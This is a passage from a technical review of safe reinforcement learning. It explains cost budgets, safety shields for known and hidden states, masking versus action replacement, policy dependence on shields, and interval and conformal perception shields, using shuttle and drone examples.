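Longer windows raised reward and lowered cost. But even at l = 4 the average cost was 34% over budget, although training used exact action values for the window model, which a real application would have to estimate. The short window and the over-budget policies from early rounds probably both contributed to the excess. These runs did not use a tightened budget because κ was not assumed to be known. At l = 4 the formula would have left a positive budget only if κ was above 0.76, which means that at least three quarters of any difference between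 beliefs disappears at each step. In a separate test at l = 3, several smaller budgets, chosen without the formula, lowered the real cost but also lowered the reward.

The full-belief policy in the table stays within the budget on average by choosing at random, at the start of each episode, between a policy that meets the budget and one that exceeds it. This is a valid solution to the problem as stated, but anyone present during an episode that uses the over-budget policy faces the higher risk.

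### Rare collisions and individual decisions

A small enough budget does limit the chance of a violation. If the cost counts violations without discounting, every episode with a violation costs at least 1, so the chance of such an episode is at most the budget. A budget of one collision per million crossings would therefore enforce the shuttle's risk limit. However, such a small cost is hard to measure during training. A policy with a collision risk of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, completes 1,000 simulated crossings without a collision 90% of the time. The measured cost is then zero, and the algorithm lowers the multiplier when it should raise it.

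One remedy is to set the cost of each action to the probability of a collision under the policy's belief, instead of recording a cost only when a collision happens. Zaccaria and colleagues define cost this way in their window model. Going after two independent "clear" readings would then add a cost of 0.00034 every time, so even a small batch would show that the policy is over the limit. But this cost is only as accurate as the sensor model. If the second reading is a stored copy of the first, the real risk is 18 times higher, and the cost used in training would not reflect the increase.

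Because a budget limits only the average, the shuttle can wait correctly at 999,999 crossings, drive in front of a visible train at the next one, and still meet a budget of one in a million. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by training a second network that sets a separate multiplier for each state. The paper warns that such networks make oscillation worse and can penalise safe states near a hazard, and it proposes a quadratic penalty to stabilise them. These multipliers still only penalise unsafe actions, and a policy can misestimate the penalty. Training under a budget can make unsafe choices rare on average, but ruling out "go" in front of a visible train requires a shield that blocks the action.

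## Blocking unsafe actions when the state is known

When a train is in plain view, a shield for the shuttle only has to block "go". Finding the actions that lead to a hazard several decisions later is harder. If the controller knows the system's state exactly, as with a drone that has a reliable position fix, engineers can compute these actions in advance.

### Working backwards from the hazard

Könighofer and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome that the model allows, however unlikely. The algorithm collects the states from which the environment can force a hazard:

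1. Start with a set D that contains only the hazard states.
2. Find every state outside D in which each action has at least one possible outcome in D, and add those states to D.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.
4. In each state outside D, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes all lie outside D.

The states left outside D are the recoverable states. In an invented example based on theirs, a drone flies through a three-row grid with a building along the east side. It can move one cell north or east, and a gust can turn either move into a diagonal step to the northeast. North of row C is open air, where the drone is always safe. The table shows which moves the shield allows in each cell.

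| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (north) | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| B | north, east | north | none (added in round 1) | building |
| A (south) | north | none (added in round 2) | none (added in round 1) | building |

Round 1 adds cells 3A and 3B to the unsafe set. From 3B, flying east hits the building, and so does flying north if there is a gust. Round 2 adds 2A, because flying north from there may end in 3B and flying east always ends in 3A or 3B. Round 3 adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. A one-move check would have accepted 2A, since no single move from there reaches the building.

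Every allowed action leads to a recoverable state, and every recoverable state has at least one allowed action. So if the drone starts in a recoverable state and the model is correct, it never hits the building, whatever the policy proposes and even if the policy is untrained. The shield blocks only actions after which the environment could force a collision. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the game, measured as the total number of states and moves between them.

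### Allowing a small risk

The game treats a rare gust as if it could come at any moment. If the probability of a gust is known, the shield can allow actions whose risk is small. Let x_h(s) be the lowest probability of reaching a hazard within h steps from state s that any choice of actions can achieve. It is 1 if s is a hazard. For all other states, x_0(s) = 0, and longer horizons follow from shorter ones:

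risk_h(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) × x_{h−1}(s′)

x_h(s) = the smallest risk_h(s, a) over all actions a

This is dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by building on the answers to shorter ones. The shield allows action a in state s if risk_h(s, a) is at most a threshold ε. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that computes all the risks once before training and stores them. Engineers can then try different thresholds without recalculating the risks.

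With a 5% chance of a gust at each move and a horizon of three steps, the drone faces these risks:

| Cell | Risk of north | Risk of east | Allowed if no risk is accepted | Allowed with ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 0.24% | north | north, east |
| 2A | 0.25% | 9.5% | none | north |
| 2B | 0 | 4.75% | north | north |
| 3A | 9.75% | 100% | none | none |
| 3B | 5% | 100% | none | none |

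A drone that flies north from 2A hits the building only if two gusts come in a row, which has a 0.05², or 0.25%, chance of happening. In 3A and 3B no action meets the threshold, so TempestPy allows only the least risky one, north.

The threshold limits the risk from the current state onwards, not the risk over a whole run. In the earlier four-decision example, a policy could therefore pass every check and still fail 34% of the time. The safe action is always available afterwards, so the shield calculates a risk of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 for the risky action at every step. A stricter shield could forbid the risky action altogether in this example, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that such a rule generally leads to situations where the shield blocks every action, even when safe policies exist.

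*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a coin toss puts the controller in one of two situations, each offering a harmless action and one that is certain to end in the hazard, and the overall probability of the hazard may not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the hazardous action in only one situation meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in the hazard. During a run, the shield has information about only one situation, yet whether it should block the hazardous action depends on what the policy would have done in the other. It must therefore either block some policies that meet the limit or allow some that do not.

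Their alternatives track past risk. An "optimistic" shield adds up the risk the policy has taken so far beyond that of the safest possible choices, and blocks any risky action that would push the sum over the limit. In the four-decision example, the first risky action uses up the whole 10%. The second would add 0.9 × 0.1 and bring the sum to 19%, so the shield blocks it. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst case for everything it has not observed, and would allow the risky action only at the fourth step, after three safe ones. In the coin example, the optimistic shield allows the failing policy, while the pessimistic shield blocks both tempting actions.

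Between these two, Heck and colleagues define "saturated" shields, which meet the overall limit but would break it if they allowed any further policy. In the coin example, a saturated shield fixes in advance which of the two situations may carry the risk. Their method works towards such a shield from large logs of past runs, allowing one more recorded choice at a time and checking the total risk after each addition. The shield must be updated only after a run ends, because updating it after every step can let unsafe policies through. For a controller that makes only a few risky decisions per mission, a simpler solution is to include the remaining risk allowance in the state, as the earlier breaker example does with the remaining operations.

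### Masking and replacement

A shield can apply its list of allowed actions before or after the policy chooses. With masking, the policy chooses only among the allowed actions. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, the masked policy sets blocked actions to zero and rescales the rest:

π_m(a | s) = π(a | s) / (sum of π(b | s) over all allowed actions b)

In a deep Q-network, the controller picks the highest-scoring action that the mask allows. The training update must also apply the mask when it estimates the value of the next state. Otherwise, the estimate can include rewards from actions that the controller can never take.

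With replacement, the policy chooses freely, and the shield substitutes another action if the choice is unsafe. Replacement is easier to add to existing software because the training algorithm needs no changes, whereas masking needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as some versions of PPO and deep Q-learning do. The substitute can be a fixed action such as braking, a random safe action, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the policy scores highest, which disturbs the learned behaviour least.

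When a shield replaces an action, the designer must decide which action gets the credit. Suppose the shuttle's policy proposes "go" in front of a train and the shield substitutes "wait", which has a penalty of 1. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to record this for training. In the table, p is an extra penalty for needing the shield.

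| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | go | −1 |
| Proposed action with penalty | go | −1 − p |
| Executed action | wait | −1 |
| Both | go, and separately wait | −1 − p for go, −1 for wait |

The first method teaches the policy that "go" in front of a train is no worse than waiting. Könighofer and colleagues recommend recording the executed action, which accurately reflects what happened. However, PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns from actions its current policy chose, and the policy did not choose "wait". *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore requires on-policy algorithms to store the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms such as deep Q-learning can learn from actions the current policy did not choose, so they can store either action.

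Krasowski and colleagues tested these choices on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five algorithm variants, two of them with discrete actions, and ten random seeds for each. No shielded agent violated the safety constraints, while the unshielded agents still did after training had converged. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than masking. Replacement also changed the policy's actions less often than projection, a third method that picks the nearest safe value of a continuous action. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the best results, better than the average of the unshielded agents. Recording the executed action made replacement perform worse.

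These averages mix discrete and continuous actions, and the masking method for continuous actions was a simple first version. *Self-Preserving Genetic Algorithms for Safe Learning in Discrete Action Spaces* (Robinette, Hamilton and Johnson, 2023) reports results for discrete actions only, and they favour masking. In one task, the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. On an 8 × 8 grid, PPO learned to reach the goal every time with either method, but training took under two minutes with masking and about five hours with replacement. On a 32 × 32 grid, the masked agent still always reached the goal, and the agent trained with replacement never did. Each of these scores comes from a single trained agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A plausible reason for the gap, which the paper gives for a similar one in another task, is that a random substitute action interrupts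 the strategy the agent is trying out, while a masked agent still chooses its own action.

Masking is the better default when the list of actions is short and the shield can check it quickly. The shuttle at the crossing has only two actions, so if the shield blocks "go", both methods execute "wait" and differ only in what the policy learns.

### Whether the policy comes to depend on the shield

A shield blocks a policy's unsafe actions during training, so the training data never include the consequences of those actions. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to test whether this makes agents unsafe without the shield. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The shield replaced unsafe actions with either a backup controller's action or a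 corrected one. After training, they tested each agent with the shield on and with it off.

Agents in these experiments sometimes came to depend on the layer. With PPO and one type of layer, agents docked successfully in two dimensions in 92% of tests with the layer on and in 34% with it off. A penalty for each intervention narrowed the gap, to 73% with the layer and 46% without. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did as well without the layer (92%) as with it (89%), and the pendulum agents did not need it. Results also differed between random seeds, so a good result from one training run is weak evidence about the next. The agents that did best without the layer were generally those trained without it and penalized for each violation, which is only an option for teams with a simulator.

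Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots to move through a shared space behind a filter that corrects unsafe movements. When they removed the filter, the policy trained with one standard algorithm collided in 98% of episodes. They attribute the collisions to two effects of the filter on training. It turns many different proposals into the same safe movement, so the algorithm overestimates the value of the unsafe ones. It also prevents near-collisions, so the training data contain hardly any examples of how to get out of one.

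Their remedy is to train the policy only on executed actions and have it imitate the filter's corrections in artificially generated near-collisions. After this training, policies that observed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without the filter, but some versions that observed the whole scene still collided in up to 8% of episodes. Both this study and that of Hamilton and colleagues use continuous actions, but the same argument applies to discrete actions. When a mask blocks "go" in front of a train, the network's score for that action never affects what happens, so training cannot directly correct it.

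A policy can depend on its shield without becoming less safe, as long as the shield stays on in deployment and works. This dependence need not limit performance either. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a fixed shield and its environment together form another MDP, so algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter eventually performs as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

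Engineers should deploy a safety-critical controller with the same version of the shield that it trained with. They should still test the policy in a simulator with the shield off. If the collision rate jumps, the shield is the only protection, and they have to treat a fault in it as a direct cause of the hazard.

### Measured effects on safety and performance

Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate shielding in two simulated tasks in which a drone delivers a package. In both tasks, they trained agents with the default settings of a version of PPO that accepts masks. They rewarded the agents for reaching the target, penalized them for collisions, and averaged the results over five runs.

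In the first task, a second drone shares the grid. The shield assumes that this drone is trying to collide, so its guarantee holds however the other drone behaves. The shielded agent never collided during training. It also learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, because the shield already handled the difficult part, which was avoiding the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many crashes.

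In the second task, the drone flies between buildings in wind that has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The researchers used a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, which has a relatively high risk of collision. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent also flew between the buildings but stayed slightly farther from the walls. With a threshold of 0, it took a long detour around a building. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training, but the agents that could take some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one with a threshold of 0.

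These experiments support the claims that a shield can speed up learning and that forbidding all risk can reduce performance. They provide little evidence about safety outside the simulator, because the shield used a model of the same small grid that the agent trained in. Könighofer and colleagues also note that shields sometimes slow learning, because they prevent mistakes the agent could learn something general from.

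A shield can also prevent a controller from doing its task. If the policy keeps proposing a blocked action and the shield always substitutes "stop", the controller stays safe but never moves again. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure on a small grid by training an agent to reach a goal and then putting new obstacles across its usual route. The agent ran into the obstacles without a shield, and with a shield that substituted "stop" it remained in front of them indefinitely.

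Dyna-Q is an algorithm that learns action values from real experience and also from simulated steps in a model of its environment. The predictive shield uses that model to look for a way around:

1. Check whether the policy's preferred actions stay safe for the next N steps. If they do, carry out the first one.
2. Otherwise, copy the action values of all states within N + 1 steps.
3. Simulate many steps among these nearby states, with the shield correcting every unsafe move, and update the copied values with the results.
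4. Choose an action from the updated copy, pass it through the shield once more, and carry it out. Then start again from the new state.

With N = 0 the agent still got caught in a loop. With N = 1 it reached the goal in about 6% more steps than the shortest route, and with N = 2 in about 5% more. Retraining in the changed grid produced the shortest route but required many more episodes. Looking further ahead took more computing time, 1.8 seconds per step for N = 2 compared with 1.2 for N = 1. The agent also makes an occasional random safe move to escape loops.

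In a second grid, a gate on the usual route stayed closed until the third step. The simple shield did best because waiting for the gate to open happened to be the fastest solution. The predictive shield took about 6% longer. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been best, but the simple shield would still have waited. Stopping is a reasonable substitute when the obstacle will soon clear, as a train usually does. If a car has broken down on the crossing, the shuttle needs another route or a person's help.

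### How large and how accurate the model must be

A shield needs a model of everything that matters to safety, and the number of states grows quickly. A shuttle model with 100 positions and 20 speeds has 2,000 states. Each additional vehicle modeled the same way multiplies that number by 2,000, so adding two gives 8 billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

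The usual remedy is to model only what affects safety. The drone's shield needs the drone's position and the wind, but not the temperature or the delivery address. Simplifying a model without removing something that matters takes expertise, and Pranger and Könighofer consider this modelling work the main remaining obstacle now that software can do the rest.

A shield that calculates only a few steps ahead during operation doesn't need a complete table, but moving objects make this difficult. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third prediction step. Those cells cover more than half of the grid, so a shield that must rule out all of them leaves the controller little room to move.

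The guarantee also holds only if the model is right. In the drone example, the modelled risk of flying north from cell 2A is 0.25%, because a collision takes two gusts, each with an independent 5% chance. If one gust is actually followed by another half the time, the risk is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. A shield with a 1% threshold would still allow the move, because it uses the modelled risk. Krasowski and colleagues say this kind of guarantee requires a model that includes every behaviour the real system can show, even if it also includes some that never occur.

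When the probabilities are unknown, engineers can estimate them from data and allow for estimation error. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a range for each transition probability from a fixed set of recordings and builds the shield for the worst values in those ranges. Suppose the data are consistent with a gust probability of up to 12%. The risk from 2A is then 0.12², or 1.4%, and the risk of flying east from 1A rises to about 1.3%. With a 1% threshold, the shield blocks that eastward move, which it allowed when the gust probability was 5%.

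The resulting guarantee holds at a stated confidence level, such as a 95% probability that every action the shield allows meets the threshold. The shield may also be more cautious than one based on the true probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the ranges during training and loosens the shield as they narrow. But the agent collects no data on actions it never takes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also updates its shield from new data, describes this as a tradeoff between safety and exploration. None of these methods protects against a variable missing from the model. For example, if gusts come in pairs and the model doesn't track the last gust, a narrow range around 5% is still wrong.

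The proof also doesn't cover the function that translates the controller's observations into a state of the model, which TempestPy requires the user to write. The shield checks the actions for that state, even if it is not the real one. Könighofer and colleagues similarly note that a shield can keep a drone out of any state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that the vision system has classified an object correctly. If the shuttle's software serves a stored image of an empty crossing, the translated state is "clear", and the shield allows "go".

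## Blocking unsafe actions when the state is hidden

When the state is hidden, an action may be safe in one possible state and cause a collision in another. A shield can require the action to be safe in every state that is still possible, or it can weigh those states by their probabilities and accept a small risk. Requiring safety in every possible state gives the stronger guarantee, but with a noisy sensor it can block every action.

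### Tracking which states are possible

Carr and colleagues base their shield on the belief support, the set of hidden states that are still possible given all observations and actions so far. After action a and observation o, the support B becomes

B′ = {s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0}

The new set contains every state that can follow a state in the old set and is consistent with the latest observation. This is the belief update, except that it tracks only whether each state is possible, not how probable it is.

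Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, give an example of a blocked action. A robot on a slippery grid moves one cell 80% of the time and two cells otherwise. It could be in column 2 or 3 of the top row, and there is an obstacle in column 5. Moving east could take it to column 3, 4 or 5, so the shield blocks the move. The shield would block the move even if the chance of being in column 3 were only 1 in 1,000, which would make the risk of a collision 1 in 5,000.

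The shield can ignore probabilities because the chance of reaching the hazard must be exactly zero, and any possible route to the hazard makes it positive. Carr and colleagues rely on a result from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020): if some policy is certain to avoid the hazard and reach the goal from one belief, then some policy can do so from every belief with the same support, meaning the same set of possible states. Such a support is called "winning" and plays the role of a recoverable state. The shield allows an action only if the next support will also be winning, whatever the agent observes.

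The requirement includes the goal because a shield that only avoided the hazard could let the controller enter a dead end, where it is safe but can never finish. But the shield does not steer the controller towards the goal. A policy that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach it, but there is no limit on how long that takes.

Some actions are useful mainly because they shorten the list of possible states. In one test task, an agent has to reach a door without meeting a faster robot, and it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the shield blocked the moves south and east, the agent scanned.

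### What the model must contain

As with a known state, a shield that only has to avoid the hazard needs a model with every transition that can occur, and extra transitions only make it more restrictive. If the controller must also reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because the shield might otherwise allow actions that depend on a route that does not exist. In both cases, the shield does not need the transition probabilities to be correct, or even included in the model.

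The guarantee no longer holds if the model omits a possible transition. For example, if the robot on the slippery grid can slide three cells but the model only includes slides of up to two, the shield may allow the robot to move east from column 2, and it can then hit the obstacle in column 5.

The model must also list every observation that can occur in each state. If the shuttle's model treats a "clear" reading as impossible when the crossing is occupied, one false reading removes "occupied" from the list of possible states, and the shield allows "go". The guarantee fails whenever an omitted error occurs, however unlikely that error is. If the model includes the false reading, the shuttle can only wait, as it would under any rule that accepts no risk. Belief-support shields therefore suit sensors whose errors have a firm limit, such as a position sensor that is never wrong by more than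 one cell.

### Results, and switching the shield off

Carr and colleagues tested their shield on six grid tasks with 37 to 5,976 states. Computing each shield took 2 to 167 seconds. They trained agents with five algorithms and used the shield as a mask. The table gives their results for REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. The figures are averages over the six tasks, with 5,000 episodes per task.

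| Training | Episodes with a violation during learning | Episodes with a violation after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem, since the shield had a correct list of the simulator's transitions. The shield's effect on learning is more informative. In the Obstacle task, a robot crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. An agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while one choosing at random from the actions the shield allowed reached the exit after about 47. A shielded agent therefore succeeds much more often while it is learning.

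Telling the agent which actions were allowed worked much less well than blocking the others. A shielded agent that received only the observation far outperformed an unshielded agent that also received the belief support and the list of allowed actions.

The shield can also lower performance. In a task where a rover must reach a far corner without running out of fuel, the shield makes it turn back to recharge whenever it might run out. When episodes were very short, an unshielded rover did better because it took the risk and often arrived in under 13 steps. The difference disappeared in longer episodes.

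Carr and colleagues give two reasons for switching a shield off after training: it may be more cautious than the task requires, and a network is easier to verify without one. They began removing the shield after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. With the gradual method, the agent experiences the penalty for some unsafe actions while the shield still blocks most of them. Violations were lower with this method, 27 compared with 1,867, but part of the difference arises because the shield stays partly active for longer. The figures after learning, 5 and 502, are a fairer comparison. Some violations still remain, and the researchers propose removal for cases where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not safety-critical. A collision with a train is safety-critical, so the shuttle's shield has to stay on.

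### Building a large shield in parts

A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, or about 137 billion for just 37 states. Most of them never occur, but computing a shield still soon takes too long. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the problem:

1. Split the states into regions, such as the four quadrants of a maze.
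2. Add to each region the states just outside it that a single action can reach, and treat them as end points.
3. Compute a separate shield for each region. If the goal lies elsewhere, use the exits towards it as the local goal.
4. During operation, track the possible states in every region and allow only the actions that all the regional shields allow.

If the robot may be in either of two quadrants, the combined shield allows only moves that both quadrants' shields allow. The paper proves that the combined shield never lets the system reach the hazard, provided that the regions cover every state and each regional shield accounts for every state in which the system may start. The proof does not guarantee that the regional shields allow any action in common, so the combined shield may block every action even when each regional shield allows some.

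For a 16 × 16 Obstacle maze, the method cut the computing time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. For a 20 × 20 maze, the single shield was not ready after 100,000 seconds, while the regional shields took 1,605. The researchers claim that they can handle models two orders of magnitude larger, but most of their figures show a smaller gain. The largest model with a stated size has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest that the single shield could handle. One other model was too large to build as a whole.

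Agents with regional shields had no violations. During learning, they completed the task in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After learning, both completed it in 95% of runs. The researchers chose the regions by hand. Splitting the model also does not solve the problem of noisy sensors, because a state that the observations cannot rule out is still possible within its region.

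### Putting ranges on the sensor's error rates

A noisy sensor calls for a shield that uses probabilities, but the sensor's error rates are themselves estimates. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace each estimated rate with a range. They assume that the transition model is known and that engineers have already built a shield for the case where the state is visible. Their method adds five steps:

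1. Collect labelled data. For each true state, count how often the perception system gives each possible output.
2. Turn each count into a range that probably contains the true rate.
3. After every action and observation, compute the set of beliefs that are consistent with some choice of rates within those ranges.
4. For each action, add up the probabilities of the states in which the known-state shield allows it. Do this for the least favourable belief in the set. The result is the action's worst-case score.
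5. Allow the action if this score is at least a threshold β.

The ranges in step 2 are Clopper–Pearson intervals. At 95% confidence, the lower end is the error rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many errors as the engineers counted. The upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. These intervals reach their stated confidence for every sample size, but they are wider than common approximations, which can be too narrow for small samples or rates near zero.

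Suppose engineers test the shuttle's sensor on 100 images of an occupied crossing, and it reads "clear" in 5 of them. The interval for this error rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. At the upper end, two independent "clear" readings leave a 0.17% chance that the crossing is occupied. The shuttle should go only if that chance is below 0.1%, so it should wait. With 50 errors in 1,000 images, the interval narrows to 3.7–6.5%, and the chance after two readings is at most 0.06%, so the shuttle can go. Both calculations take the 90% rate of correct "clear" readings as known. Even with no errors in 100 images, the interval extends to 3.6%.

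All the intervals have to be correct at the same time. TaxiNet, a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway, has 16 states and 16 possible outputs, which gives 256 intervals. To be 95% sure that they all contain their true rates, the engineers can allow each interval a failure probability of only about 0.02%, which makes the intervals even wider.

In step 3, the exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to store after a few updates, so the shield keeps only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. It finds each bound by linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Two parts of Bayes' rule are not linear. The rule multiplies an uncertain belief by an uncertain error rate, and the method replaces this product with linear inequalities that all its possible values satisfy. The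 rule also divides by the total probability, and a change of variables removes this division without affecting the answer. The resulting bounds may be too wide but never too narrow, so the approximation can make the shield block more actions than the exact set would, but never allow one that the exact set would block.

Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states that do not change between readings. The probability of state 1 is currently between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7–0.9 in state 1 and 0.2–0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 combines the lowest prior with the rates that favour state 2 most:

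0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

The highest combines the opposite extremes:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871

If an action is safe only in state 1, its worst-case score is 0.538, so a shield blocks it at a threshold of 0.6 and allows it at 0.5. A shield that used only the midpoints (0.5, 0.8 and 0.3) would calculate a probability of 0.727 and allow the action at either threshold.

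### How quickly the guarantee decays

Let γ be the lowest probability that an action approved by the known-state shield keeps the system safe for one more step. If all the error rates are within their intervals, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

(β × γ)^H

In the paper's test models, γ is 1, so the guarantee depends only on the threshold β and the number of steps. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, the guarantee is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The table compares the guarantee with the results of 200 simulated TaxiNet runs at each threshold. A run is "stuck" if the shield blocks every action.

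| Threshold β | Guaranteed chance of no failure in 20 steps | Measured share without failure | Stuck rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% | 21.5% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 66% | 26.5% |

The measured results are much better than the guarantee because the proof assumes the worst permitted risk at every step. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of no failure over 20 steps would require a threshold of about 0.997. The highest threshold tested was 0.95, and in more than a quarter of the runs at that level, there was already at least one step at which the shield blocked every action.

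### Failures and stuck runs

Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields using the same controller, a deep Q-network trained without a shield. The network received the last ten observations and actions. When the shield blocked the network's choice, it was replaced with a random allowed action. Each run ended when the controller failed, got stuck, or safely reached the end of the task. The table shows the results for each shield. For shields with a threshold, Scarbro and Mangal chose the threshold that gave the fewest failures. Obstacle is a 7 × 7 version of the maze with only three observations for 50 states.

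| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 80.5% |
| Single belief, using point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52.5% |
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1% | 99% |
| Belief support | 9% | 91% | 1% | 99% |

The belief-support shield found no winning support in TaxiNet, so it blocked nearly every run at the start. It also blocked nearly every run in Obstacle, although Carr and colleagues had used it successfully on a similar maze. Scarbro and Mangal had added noise to the observations, so each reading ruled out fewer states.

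The interval shield had fewer failures than the single-belief shield in both tasks, but the size of its advantage in TaxiNet is uncertain. Its 25.5% failure rate there was the lowest from nine thresholds, and the neighboring thresholds gave 43.5% and 34%. The single-belief shield's rate was about 36% at both of its highest thresholds. When the researchers searched within the intervals for the error rates that caused the most failures, the interval shield still had a lower failure rate, 27% against 37.5%. All these tests drew the true error rates from inside the intervals, so they do not cover a real camera that is worse than its data suggested.

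Which shield is best depends on how much worse a failure is than a stuck run. When its threshold was chosen to complete as many runs as possible, the single-belief shield failed in 36% of TaxiNet runs and got stuck in only 1%. The interval shield is better than the single-belief shield if a failure is more than about twice as bad as a stuck run. If a failure is more than about four times as bad, the belief-support shield is better than either in both tasks, even though it never completed a run. An aircraft leaving the taxiway is surely worse than four aircraft stopping on it. For a safety-critical controller, these results therefore support better sensors more strongly than they support any of the shields.

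These experiments also counted stuck runs as harmless because the simulation ended when a run got stuck. A deployed system has to take a fallback action at that point, and engineers should include that action's failures when they compare shields.

The interval method is slow, taking 83 milliseconds per decision in TaxiNet, compared with 9 microseconds for a single belief. That is fast enough for a shuttle that decides once a second, but the method was impractical for the two larger models, with 82 and 344 states. A faster variant tracks 500 sample beliefs instead of computing bounds. It took 21 milliseconds and failed in 26.5% of TaxiNet runs, but it can miss the worst belief and has no guarantee. Sheng and colleagues warn of a similar problem in belief-support shields that use a particle filter. If a state has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 500 independent samples miss it 61% of the time,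 and the shield then treats it as impossible.

In the 82-state model of balancing a pole on a cart, each observation nearly identified the state, and every shield that could run completed at least 97% of runs. The interval method's extra computation is worth considering only when single observations are ambiguous and the model is small.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction is another way to allow for perception errors. It turns a network's single best guess into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The usual procedure is:

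1. Set aside N labelled examples that the network has not trained on.
2. Give each one a score for how wrong the network was, such as one minus the probability it assigned to the true state.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (N + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. With 199 examples, this is the 190th smallest.
4. For a new image, include every state whose score would be no higher than this cut-off.

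If the cut-off is 0.9, the set contains every state the network assigns a probability of at least 10%. If the network assigns an image 85% "clear" and 15% "occupied", the set contains both states.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that allows an action only if it is safe for every state in this set. The paper tests the shield on a simulated taxiing task with 5,500 camera images. Higher confidence levels produced larger sets, which led to fewer failures but more runs in which the agent got stuck.

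Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with their own, using the images from the earlier study. At 99.5% confidence, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95% confidence, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The conformal shield uses only the current image and treats all the states in its set alike, which probably explains why no setting between these extremes worked well. This comparison is less precise than the one above because the paper's error margins for the interval shield match 100 runs, not the stated 200.

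### Why a new policy breaks the conformal guarantee

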